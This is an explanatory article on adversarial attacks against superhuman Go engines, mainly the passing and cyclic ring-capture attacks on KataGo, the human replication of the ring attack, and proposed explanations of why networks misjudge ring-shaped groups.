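Lee Sedol said he retired in November 2019 because, even if he became the number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In a 2024 interview, he said that losing to AI had felt like the collapse of his entire world and that he could no longer enjoy the game.

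He played one more match that December, against HanDol, an engine from the South Korean company NHN. Lee received a two-stone handicap in the first and third games and none in the second. He won the first game and lost the other two. Before the 2016 match, he had said he could give AlphaGo a handicap of one or two stones.

All this evidence came from people trying to play good Go. It supported the claim that engines were much stronger in ordinary play, but few people had looked for the worst case. To look for it, researchers needed an engine they could play against as often as they liked.

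### The open engines

DeepMind did not release AlphaGo, whose code Silver called "prohibitively intricate". Other groups rebuilt the method from the published papers and released their programs for free, so anyone with a good graphics card could run a strong engine at home.

*Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that Facebook's ELF OpenGo trained for two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs). It then won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Volunteers, rather than a company, provided the computing time to train Leela Zero. *Learning to Play* (2026) also lists PhoenixGo, from the Chinese company Tencent, which came with a trained network.

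The projects were not fully independent. ELF's network could run inside Leela Zero's program, and Wu notes that Leela Zero sometimes trained on data from stronger ELF networks, which probably sped up its learning. A weakness in one engine could therefore easily appear in another.

The next engine, KataGo, beat ELF in 400-game matches that Wu ran on the same hardware. It won 246 games in one match and 254 in another, a lead of roughly 80 to 100 Elo points. KataGo had trained for 513 GPU-days, compared with about 28,000 for ELF. By 2022 the project had used more than 15,000 GPU-days to train its networks, and Wang and colleagues considered KataGo the strongest publicly available engine.

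One reason to think KataGo would beat the professionals is that it beat ELF, which had beaten them. This reasoning assumes that strength is transitive, which seems safe for ordinary play because these engines all try to play good Go and differ mainly in how well they do it. But these results don't show how KataGo would do against an opponent that plays badly against everyone else.

### Ladders

Wang and colleagues list the known weaknesses of Go engines, drawing largely on discussions with David Wu, KataGo's creator. One involves the ladder, often the first tactic a beginner learns. In a ladder, one side chases a group diagonally across the board and never lets it have more than two liberties.

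Suppose White has a stone at D4, Black has stones at C4, C5 and D3, and it is Black's turn:

1. Black plays E4. White's stone has one liberty left, at D5.
2. White extends to D5 and now has two liberties, D6 and E5.
3. Black plays D6, leaving only E5.
4. White extends to E5 and again has two liberties, E6 and F5.
5. Black plays F5, leaving only E6.

Move 5 has the same effect as move 1, one line further up and one line to the right. At every step White has only one way to run, and Black has only one good way to chase, because taking the other liberty would let White extend to three liberties. If no other stones are in the way, the pattern continues to the top right corner, where Black captures 30 stones with move 59.

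The result changes if White also has a stone at Q16, a common opening move twelve lines from where the ladder starts. The ladder proceeds as before until move 46, when White plays P16 and connects to the extra stone. The group now has three liberties and escapes. Black is left with a staircase of weak stones, and White can threaten two of them at once in many places, so the extra stone often decides the game.

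Human players read a ladder by following the diagonal with their eyes, but ladders are hard for engines. The network connects D4 with Q16 only after many layers, and the search needs at least 59 search passes along this line to reach the capture. If a tenth of the remaining passes leave the line at each step, only about one in 500 gets to the end. Wang and colleagues report that engines still make ladder mistakes with thousands of visits per move.

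AlphaGo Zero had to learn ladders without help. Silver said that early in training it sometimes played them out across the whole board, even when it was already quite good at the rest of the game. In the games DeepMind analysed, the fully trained version correctly read every ladder that mattered.

KataGo uses a separate, hand-written routine to work out which stones a ladder can capture, and gives the answer to the network as part of its input. This solved the problem, according to Wang and colleagues, but it only works when programmers know about a weakness and can write a routine for it.

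### Other known weaknesses

**Liberty counts.** Engines occasionally miss that they or their opponent can capture a group on the next move. The known cases involved very large groups in slightly unusual positions, which an intermediate human player would have judged correctly. In the question session with Silver, one participant described similar failures in JueYi, a Chinese engine built on the 2016 AlphaGo design. The participant roughly estimated that in about 10% of its games against top professionals, JueYi ignored a large race to capture and so lost a huge group.

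The participant suspected that the problem lay in how the engine received its liberty counts. The 2016 design had separate inputs for one to seven liberties and a single input for eight or more. Groups with nine and twelve liberties therefore looked the same, although the difference decides who wins a capturing race. Silver's reply dealt only with ladders, so this explanation remains a guess. KataGo's designers added a routine that counts liberties and passes the counts to the network. The cyclic attack later showed that KataGo could still misjudge large groups that form a loop.

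**Long opening sequences.** One of the most complicated joseki, or standard corner sequences, is Mi Yuting's flying dagger, named after the Chinese professional. Some of its variations contain unusual moves that a player must find to avoid falling behind. An engine that learns from self-play can fail to learn these moves. If the policy network gives the crucial move a very low prior probability, the search rarely tries it, few training games contain it, and the prior stays low. Wu added a large collection of these variations to KataGo's training. According to Wang and colleagues, other engines still played some of them poorly.

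In mirror Go, a player copies the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board. Designers usually don't train engines against this, but it rarely matters, because a long game gives the engine many chances to play a good move that also breaks the symmetry. Mirror Go can win the occasional game when no such move comes up.

**Ring-shaped groups.** Wu also knew that engines could misjudge groups that form a loop. Such groups are rare in normal play, and nobody knew that an opponent could create them on purpose and win with them repeatedly.

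Wang and colleagues add that the best engines make mistakes that fit no category, and that fixing these may simply mean building a stronger engine.

A person had to notice each of these weaknesses before anyone could fix it, and fixing KataGo did not fix other engines. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a newly trained engine, rated at about the level of a top professional, that played three games against the professionals Yilun Yang and Ryan Li. The engine lost one game, largely because of a weakness that early versions of KataGo also had.

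### Two early attacks

Researchers can train a program to find another program's weaknesses instead of waiting for players to stumble on them. Timbers and colleagues, whose work on exploitability began with small games such as Leduc poker, also tried this on Go, against a privately held replica of AlphaZero. The original AlphaZero was strong, beating the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

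The attacking program learned much as AlphaZero did, except that its search used the target's own policy to predict the target's replies. It could therefore look for moves that worked against this particular engine, even if a better player would have refuted them. Training started against a target with little search and moved on to targets with more. Wang and colleagues report that the attacker won 90% of its games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move.

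The stronger the replica was, the more impressive the 65% win rate is. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 800 visits the replica played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. The win rate alone doesn't show that the attacker had found a specific weakness. KataGo won nearly 64% of its games in one of its matches against ELF simply by playing better Go. An attacker that beats the engine but loses to players whom the engine beats easily would be stronger evidence of a weakness.

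In 2022 Lan and colleagues added two moves to Go positions, chosen to confuse KataGo. The added moves barely changed KataGo's own evaluation of who was winning when it used 800 visits. With fewer than 50 visits, however, KataGo could make serious mistakes in the altered positions.

Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's network also receives the recent moves as input, and in the altered positions this history implies that KataGo has just played a seemingly poor move. A real opponent cannot force it to play such a move. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

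The objection is right about what counts as an attack in a real game, but artificial positions can still reveal gaps in what an engine has learned. Wang and colleagues built one in which Black has several separate columns of stones and can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two columns, Black connects them at once; otherwise, Black connects any two. Once all the columns are connected, Black can capture a large white group. When KataGo played both sides from this position, Black lost 40% of the games, probably because one mistake in a long series of moves is enough to lose.

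The tests were also limited because Lan and colleagues treated KataGo's judgement at 800 visits as correct. They would therefore have missed any position that KataGo misjudged just as badly with that much search.

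## Programs trained to beat KataGo, 2022–2023

Timbers and colleagues left open whether their attacking program had found a specific weakness in the AlphaZero replica or had learned to play better Go. In 2022 Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, which anyone can download and test. Their first program won by exploiting a quirk in how computers score finished games, and many Go players refused to count its wins. Their second program won by capturing huge groups that a beginner could have saved.

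### Training against a single opponent

The program that learns to attack is called the adversary, and the engine it attacks is called the victim. The victim was KataGo's latest network with a reliable rating. The network stayed frozen throughout, so KataGo never learned from its losses.

The adversary's network starts with random weights. It has six blocks of layers where KataGo's has forty, so each evaluation takes nearly 50 times less computation. Training follows the same loop as self-play, except that KataGo plays the other side. After each game, the training program adjusts the adversary's network to better match the moves its search ranked highest and the result of the game. Unlike a self-play opponent, which improves as fast as the engine does, KataGo keeps making the same mistakes, so training rewards the adversary only for learning Go that exploits them.

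The adversary also searches differently, following the usual selection rule on its own turns but picking KataGo's moves at random, using the probabilities from KataGo's policy network. It averages results only from finished games and positions where the adversary is to move.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a move wins for the adversary unless KataGo finds one exact reply, and KataGo's policy network gives that reply a probability of 10%. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent is looking for the best reply, so it soon concentrates on the refutation, and the move's average sinks towards −1. The adversary's search meets the refutation only one time in ten, so the average settles near

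0.9 × (+1) + 0.1 × (−1) = +0.8

and the adversary plays the move. Unlike the averaging that Kierulf blamed for AlphaGo's wild moves in game 4, this averaging covers blunders that the opponent really does make.

The adversary's prediction of KataGo's moves is accurate only when KataGo plays without search. The adversary could instead run KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns, but this takes far more computation. If the adversary uses 600 visits and simulates 100 for KataGo each time, one move takes about 60,000 visits. Wang and colleagues therefore mostly predicted KataGo's moves without simulating its search, even when KataGo did search.

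A network that starts out random and plays only against KataGo's best version would lose every game and learn almost nothing. Wang and colleagues solved this with a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong opponents. The first adversary began against an older KataGo network and moved on to the next whenever it won more than half its games. It faced six networks in all, none of which used search.

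### The passing attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's latest network playing without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo's network.

The adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where they have no chance of living. KataGo surrounds everything else and is far ahead by human standards. It then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. FAR AI's project page *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the adversary gets points for its corner because there are no enemy stones in it. KataGo gets nothing for its much larger area because the adversary's stray stones are still there and the Tromp–Taylor rules treat them as alive.

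Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them and won the other three. After its last move, it always rated its chance of winning above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move away from losing by 86 points. The adversary's small network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, almost exactly its actual win rate. Neural networks can therefore learn to judge such positions, but KataGo's had not. One older KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to a program that chose its moves at random.

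### The dispute over scoring

Many Go players thought the result was meaningless. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs*, a commenter who plays a lot of Go pointed out that KataGo had correctly judged the adversary's stones to be dead. Two human players would have agreed to remove the stones, or played on until their status was clear, and KataGo would have won easily.

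The commenter also suspected that KataGo had trained under different rules from those in the test. KataGo's self-play used the Tromp–Taylor rules, except that a player did not have to capture dead stones inside territory surrounded by "pass-alive" groups, which the opponent could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row. If KataGo's territory in these games had met that condition, KataGo would have won under its training rules, and the difference in rules would have explained the whole result.

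But the territory did not meet the condition. One of the researchers replied that KataGo would lose the published games under every area-scoring rule set it has ever supported. The network also receives the current rules as part of its input. The commenter looked up the definition of pass-alive and withdrew the claim. KataGo has an option to pass early as a courtesy, but the researchers had turned it off, so it does not explain the early passes.

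The same argument took place in xutw21's Reddit thread *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, where Adam Gleave told the Go expert Kellin Pelrine that the team had not changed KataGo's scoring rules. Pelrine did not co-author the paper's first version, but he joined the team and analysed the games for the next one.

A second objection was more serious. According to a commenter in the LessWrong discussion, KataGo's creator, David Wu, tried to reproduce the attack and found that the policy network did pass in these positions, but that even a tiny amount of search stopped KataGo from passing. This makes sense because the trap is only two moves deep. Once the search tries a pass by KataGo followed by a pass by the adversary, it reaches a finished game that KataGo has lost.

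The first version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (2022), by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, reported in its abstract a win rate above 80% when KataGo used enough search to be "near-superhuman", which meant 64 visits per move. The researchers later repeated the tests with settings closer to those of real matches. The adversary then won only 15.3% of its games against KataGo with 8 visits, and it could not exploit KataGo with 32 or more. A version that simulated KataGo's search won 87.8% at 8 visits but just 8% at 16. So Wu was essentially right, and the passing attack works only against KataGo with almost no search.

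KataGo did make a mistake about when to stop playing under the rules it was using, but it would have made no difference against a person. Some commenters thought the mistake wasn't worth fixing, since such positions hardly ever occur and KataGo handles them correctly with a little search.

A specialist in multi-agent systems made a different criticism on Twitter, writing that it was already textbook knowledge that simple self-play does not produce unexploitable players. The researchers behind the attack replied that most of the machine learning experts they had asked beforehand expected it to fail. Both can be true, because the theory does not predict how hard it is to find a particular engine's weakness.

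### Blocking the trick

Wang and colleagues responded to the scoring objection by patching KataGo so that it could not pass while it still had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The passing adversary then lost every game, including all 1,000 in one test, which showed that it had won only because KataGo passed early.

The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo. The new curriculum had 28 steps, starting with a KataGo network as small as the adversary's own and working up to the latest one. They then kept that network and increased its search to 2 visits per move, then 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072.

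The patch created a new weakness. In a position called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whichever side plays there first loses its stones. Both players should leave it alone, but the patched KataGo had to move somewhere. In one example, the normal KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched one plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. An adversary trained from an early KataGo network learned to set up such positions. It beat the patched KataGo this way but lost to the normal one, so any new attack had to work against both.

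### The cyclic attack in one game

The adversary trained on the long curriculum wins by capturing a ring of stones. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a typical game, in which the adversary played White and the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move.

In moves 1–19, the adversary plays strange, inferior moves. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in its place would be just as far ahead.

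At move 20, the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board. Its shape, a square four, normally cannot make two eyes, so any experienced player would consider it dead. For the rest of the game, the adversary mostly plays near the edge, on the second and third lines, and leaves the centre to KataGo. This probably helps it later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it often ignores the adversary's moves there.

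**Moves 74–188.** The adversary, playing white, uses its dead stones to help surround KataGo's stones in the top left. KataGo's stones there gradually form a ring around the dead white group. Other white stones surround the ring, which is cut off from the rest of KataGo's stones.

At move 189, KataGo can still save the ring and win by a huge margin, but it plays elsewhere. Several simple moves would work, and someone who has played for only a few months might find one.

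After that the ring cannot escape. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but KataGo cannot recover what it has lost.

KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. The high estimates are in one sense correct, because KataGo would still win with good play until very late. But they give KataGo no sign that it needs to defend the ring while it still can.

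Pelrine studied games from different stages of the adversary's training and found that it developed this strategy gradually. Its early wins followed no consistent pattern. After about 220 million training steps, it was trapping large groups of any shape, with many kos and single stones under threat around them, but it won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. By 270 million steps it was mostly using rings. It began to win consistently against stronger search only near 500 million steps, when it learned to set traps that closed several moves before the capture.

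The attack also needs space. On boards smaller than 12 by 12, the adversary builds no rings and wins no games.

### Win rates and costs

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these tests:

| KataGo's search | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| None | Normal | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | Normal | 1,000 | 97.3% |
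| 1 million visits | Normal | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | Normal | 50 | 72% |

The results against the normal version rule out the patch as the cause. The two lowest figures come from only 50 games each, so they are much less precise than the others. The true win rate could be from about 69% to 91% at one million visits, and from about 58% to 84% at ten million.

The adversary wins by large margins. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* lists ten sample games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost two by more than 150. It gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it either captures a huge group or loses badly.

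The adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days to train, or six years on a single V100. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Most of it went to the victim's search towards the end of the curriculum. The adversary trained on about one million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits.

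Timbers and colleagues proposed measuring how hard a program is to beat by the training needed to find a winning line. By that measure, KataGo was harder to beat than the passing attack had suggested, because the second adversary needed about a hundred times as much training as the first. That amount was still well within reach of a university group, and far less than a new engine as strong as KataGo would need.

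### A novice beats the adversary

The adversary is still not good at Go. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice player, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. He also beat the passing adversary twice, each time by more than 250 points.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo would easily beat a novice, and the novice beats the adversary, as in rock-paper-scissors. Under the Elo formula, a 97.3% win rate would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo with 4,096 visits, but in ordinary play it is a beginner. Wang and colleagues opened it to the public for a month on the Go server KGS, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu. Kyu are the grades below amateur dan level, and a higher number means a weaker player.

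The adversary's search requires a model of its opponent, and in the games against Wang that model was KataGo without search. The adversary might have done better with a model of how Wang really played, but the researchers doubt that this would have changed the results, because it does poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

These losses show that the adversary beat KataGo by exploiting a weakness, not by playing better Go, which settles the question Timbers and colleagues had left open.

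### What more search cures

After the first version of the paper, it seemed that more search might protect programs from adversaries in general. Discover's *Adversarial Attack Beats Near-Superhuman AI Go Player* (2022) quotes the researchers as saying that, if nobody found better attacks, "search may be a viable defense against adversaries".

Search does help against the cyclic attack. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move, found the last position in each where it could still have won, and gave it more time to think:

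| Visits | Positions where KataGo's first choice was a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

These games came from an earlier version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The final version sets deeper traps. The researchers found that in 25 of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, an average of 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture, compared with 6.4 in 25 wins from the earlier test. The two extra moves matter because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each move, and the policy network directs most of the visits elsewhere.

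KataGo also needs far more search to recognize these deeper traps. The researchers took five positions from games it had lost with one million visits per move and gave it one billion visits to find a winning move. It chose a losing move in all five. Ten million visits, a hundredth of that number, take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The falling win rates in the first table also make search look more protective than it is. The adversary predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo were not searching, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with one million visits, and in five of those it had reached a winning position and then let KataGo escape. When the researchers had the adversary simulate KataGo's search in those five positions, it found the right move each time, though in one case only with 100,000 simulated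 visits. Winning all five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%.

To finish the games in a reasonable time, KataGo ran its search in parallel, using 10 threads for one million visits and 1,024 threads for ten million. More threads usually make an engine weaker for the same number of visits, so KataGo might have lost fewer of the ten-million-visit games if it had searched on a single thread.

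### From "professional-level" to "superhuman"

The paper's title changed along with the attack. The 2022 version claimed to beat only "professional-level" engines and described KataGo with search as "near-superhuman". One workshop abstract, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, gives a win rate above 50% against KataGo with search, while the other gives more than 80%. The version that appeared at a major machine learning conference in July 2023 has "superhuman" in its title. The cyclic attack justifies the change, because the earlier passing attack had worked reliably only against KataGo without search, which Wang and colleagues estimate to be about as strong as a weak professional.

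No one had tested this version of KataGo in a long series of games against top professionals, so the claim that it is superhuman with 4,096 visits is based on indirect comparisons. ELF OpenGo had won 20 straight games against professionals, and the researchers assume it would win at least 90% of its games against the best human. They then estimate each KataGo version's relative strength from games between engines. On a scale where the world's top player had 3,845 Elo points, they put KataGo at about 2,740 without search, 3,060 with 8 visits and 4,500 with 512.

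Twenty wins in a row statistically rule out only a win rate below about 83%, so they don't quite establish the 90%. The chain also assumes transitivity, which seems safe here because it includes no adversaries. KataGo with 512 visits is already about 650 points above the best human, so KataGo with 4,096 visits would still be superhuman in ordinary play even if the estimate were off by several hundred points.

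### Privileged access and a frozen victim

The adversary had advantages that no human challenger has had. It could look up KataGo's move probabilities in any position, and it played about a million training games. Lee Sedol played five games against AlphaGo and had no access to its networks. If KataGo had been as private as AlphaGo, the researchers could not have trained the adversary this way.

But this access mattered more for finding the weakness than for using it. The adversary also won a few games against two engines whose networks it had never consulted, and people later learned to carry out the attack by hand. In a discussion of the team's post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player suggests that the adversary did so much worse against other engines because it had learned particular sequences for luring KataGo into forming a ring. Another engine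 chooses differently among moves that are almost equally good, so the sequence breaks down. The player adds that all current engines misjudge the ring in the same way once it is on the board.

The other complaint is that KataGo was frozen and could not learn from its losses. A human who lost a huge ring of stones would be more careful in the next game, but KataGo fell into the same trap a thousand times. The win rates are therefore a poor guide to how often the adversary would beat an opponent that learns. A single loss would have been enough to show that KataGo has a weakness, and the 97.3% win rate shows that an opponent can exploit it repeatedly.

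Still, freezing KataGo was fair. People use it in this form, and it was also frozen in the games that earned it a superhuman rating. A perfect player could use the same strategy in every game, publish it in advance and still never do worse than the result of perfect play by both sides. KataGo lost because it made mistakes, and freezing it only meant that it kept making them.

An engine that changes is harder for any one adversary to beat. As the passing adversary specialised in beating KataGo's latest network, its win rate against an older, weaker network fell to about 22%. The cyclic adversary also lost most of its games against KataGo networks that had since trained on ring positions, until the researchers trained it further against those networks.

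## Humans learn the attack, and why engines misjudge ring-shaped groups

The adversary needed the equivalent of six years on one graphics processor to find the cyclic attack, but people can learn it by studying the adversary's games. By February 2023 Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, had used it to beat several engines. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post, rates him at about 6 dan amateur, very strong but below professional level. According to FAR AI, he studied the adversary's game records beforehand and had no computer help during the games.

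### Pelrine's games

| Engine | Search | Handicap he gave | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | its usual KGS settings | none | won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | its usual KGS settings | 3, 5 and 9 stones | won every game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | none | won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | none | won |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | none | won |

JBXKata005 is a custom version of KataGo with no connection to Wang's team, and it was the strongest program available on the KGS server at the time. Pelrine captured the ring in all 15 games, but he lost one because the program had enough points elsewhere. With so few games, his true win rate against JBXKata005 could be anywhere from 68% to almost 100%, and against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits it could be anywhere from 30% to 93%.

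The most striking win came against an engine that had a nine-stone handicap. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with that head start would beat practically any opponent. The handicap didn't prevent the loss, because the attack concedes most of the board anyway. Capturing a ring of 40 stones takes 40 points from the engine and gives them to its opponent, a swing of 80 points before counting the space inside. A player on the Chinese video site Bilibili also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones.

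Pelrine beat KataGo at 100,000 visits. The adversary had beaten it at ten million, so one reader of the LessWrong post asked whether Pelrine had faced a weakened version. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman beyond 128 visits, and 100,000 is nearly 800 times that. Pelrine's opponent also used a newer network, which David Wu had trained for a tournament and which was probably at least as strong as the one the adversary attacked. But FAR AI shows only one game against each engine at 100,000 visits, so these wins are weak evidence of how often he would succeed.

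Another reader thought a computer deserved the credit, since a training program had found the strategy. The post's author compared Pelrine to a chess player who prepares an idea with an engine and then has to recognise when it applies. The comparison fits these games well, because Pelrine had no fixed sequence to repeat and had to build the trap in a different position each time.

### How a human carries out the attack

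Wang and colleagues and the LessWrong post describe essentially the same method:

1. Start a small group inside an area that the engine controls. It may have just enough room to live, or it may be dead.
2. Let the engine surround this group, so that its stones join up into a ring. In the game against KataGo, Pelrine arranged the position so that filling the last gap in the ring was actually KataGo's best move.
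3. Surround the ring from outside. The outer stones don't need two eyes, but they must stop the ring from connecting to the engine's other groups.
4. Fill the ring's liberties. The human may appear to be losing the race to capture, but the engine usually plays elsewhere instead of fighting. The human answers only the threats that matter.

Throughout, the human also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

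In the four games that Wang and colleagues illustrate, Pelrine had the inside group in place between moves 36 and 61 and the ring surrounded between moves 122 and 156, and the games ended between moves 199 and 237. His encirclements were often loose, and a competent human opponent would have punished the risks he took. In the nine-stone game, the engine could still have made two eyes or captured important stones at move 141. Against Leela Zero, he passed up a safe connection at move 95 to surround the ring sooner.

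The defence is much simpler than the attack. The engine only has to capture the inside group before the ring runs out of liberties. The inside group has few liberties and no way to gain more, and capturing it gives the ring the space its stones occupied. Connecting the ring to a safe group or capturing some of the outer stones also works.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that amateurs find a correct defence almost every time. This assumes that an observer who knows how the game will go chooses when the human takes over, so the result shows that the defence is easy to find for someone looking for it. Noticing the danger unprompted is a little harder, but Tony Wang, a novice, did so in both his games against the adversary.

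### Other engines

The adversary did much worse against other engines than against KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested it, without further training, against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo at 80,000. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5%). The samples are too small to show that ELF resists the attack better than Leela Zero does.

In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a commenter took these low rates as a sign that the problem was specific to KataGo. Tony Wang replied that the adversary had won those games with the cyclic attack, and that even 3.5% was far too high for such a weak player. Under the Elo formula, a player who wins 3.5% of games is rated about 575 points below the opponent. A player that far below the world's top-ranked player, then rated 3,828, would be rated about 3,250 and rank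 in the world's top 250. Since ELF is stronger than any human, a player who wins 3.5% of games against it should have at least top professional strength, yet the adversary loses to Wang himself. The commenter withdrew the objection.

Wang's reply is convincing, because the adversary won five of its 142 games against ELF and an ordinary beginner would not win even one. Wu thought the main reason for the low win rates was probably that the adversary had learned to beat KataGo and had never practised against Leela Zero or ELF. The adversary also used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, even when it was playing Leela Zero or ELF, but Wang was not sure that a more accurate model would have helped. Pelrine won two thirds of his games against Leela Zero, although Leela Zero used only about a tenth as much search.

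More direct evidence comes from Wu, who entered ring positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero. All three misjudged them badly. Wang and colleagues report that other people have used the attack to beat ELF, Leela Zero, the research engine Sai and FineArt, a private engine from Tencent. Tony Wang's evidence for a second Chinese engine, Golaxy, was weaker because it came from a video of the engine misjudging prepared positions, which an opponent would still have to reach in a real game.

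The weakness is therefore common, but these engines are not independent tests of it, because they probably all learned in much the same way as AlphaZero.

### Inside KataGo's network

KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture, but the estimate can be unstable. In one randomly chosen game, it swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, while the adversary's own estimate changed much more slowly.

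Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself causes the error by comparing pairs of nearly identical positions. In one position of each pair, KataGo's stones form a closed ring, and in the other, the researchers moved or recoloured one or two stones to break it. In two of the pairs, this change leaves every group's liberties and the best next moves the same and alters the score by at most a point. Many KataGo networks still evaluate the two positions very differently.

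The researchers then looked for the layer where the network's numbers for the two positions diverge. Each layer produces 256 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for every point on the board. The numbers are fairly similar for both positions at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differ across the whole board.

The same channels stood out when the researchers gave one ring position to both the original network and a later one that had trained on ring positions. Training on rings had changed the network's output in much the same way as breaking the ring did. As a check, the researchers changed a stone in a position where the ring was already broken, and those channels showed nothing unusual.

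This links the channels to rings but doesn't show that the channels cause the misjudgment. The networks trained on rings begin to differ from the others well before layer 26, most clearly from about layer 21, so the unusual channels may only be passing on an earlier error. Wang and colleagues suggest targeting the channels in experiments that alter the network directly, which could test whether changing them corrects the evaluation.

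### Wu's explanation

Wu has proposed a specific error that would produce this pattern. He set it out in the comments under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, and Wu's argument assumes that each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a large group, the network could learn to pass a running total from stone to stone:

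total passed on = this stone's own liberties + totals received from its other neighbours

For example, a row of four stones might have 2, 1, 0 and 3 liberties, with none shared between stones to keep the count simple. The first stone passes on 2, the second adds 1 and passes on 3, the third adds 0 and passes on 3, and the fourth adds 3 to reach the correct total of 6. The other stones also reach 6, because the stones pass totals in both directions. The method also works for a group with branches, since every branch comes to an end.

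A ring has no end, so the totals keep going round. Suppose a square ring has six stones on each side, 20 in all, and six liberties. After 20 layers, a total has gone round once and starts counting the same liberties again. After 40 layers, each stone has received a count of 12 from each direction, and the network counts at least 24 liberties where there are six. If the surrounding group also has six, whoever moves first wins the race. But by the network's count, the ring is at least 18 liberties ahead, so KataGo plays elsewhere and loses the ring.

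According to Wu's 2019 paper, the liberty counts in KataGo's input cover only groups with one, two or three liberties. The network has to compute higher counts itself.

To avoid double counting, KataGo would have to keep track of which stones it had already included. Another comment in the discussion compares the double counting to a common programming mistake. A routine that walks through a network of points works on branching shapes but keeps revisiting the same points on loops, because the programmer forgot to record which ones it had visited. The correct method needs more memory and would rarely have helped KataGo. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In professional play, one comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, but the network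 needs only a few layers to recognise them.

The LessWrong post expressed doubt that this explanation was complete, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu answered that this supports his explanation, since KataGo fails only when the stones form a large loop. He had edited many positions to break the ring while keeping the inside group surrounded, and the error disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay inside or outside.

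These tests show that the loop matters, but they don't show that the network counts liberties in this way. Wu said he was more than 70% confident that his account was broadly right, even if some details were wrong. KataGo can also misjudge a ring with one stone missing, which complicates the account. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network probably still treats it as a ring. This would fit Wu's account if the network also passes totals between stones that it expects to connect.

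An engine with a non-convolutional architecture is also vulnerable to the attack, so convolution cannot be the whole cause. The other part of Wu's argument, that rings are too rare in training for the network to learn them properly, does not depend on the architecture.

### How self-play preserves the error

In theory, self-play can produce a player with no weaknesses. In fictitious play, an idealised method that George Brown described in 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best counter to the average of the opponent's past play. In rock-paper-scissors, if the opponent has mostly played rock, the best counter is paper, and once paper becomes too common, it is scissors. Over time, each option's share approaches a third, and nobody can exploit that mixture. The method works for all finite two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

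In rock-paper-scissors, a player who prepares only for the opponent's latest strategy switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating the previous strategy each time but never improving overall.

Engine training falls well short of the ideal. KataGo learns from a large store of recent games, not just those of its latest version, but it never computes the best possible counter to its own play. It only adjusts its network towards moves that its search ranked highly, and the search mainly explores moves the network already suggests.

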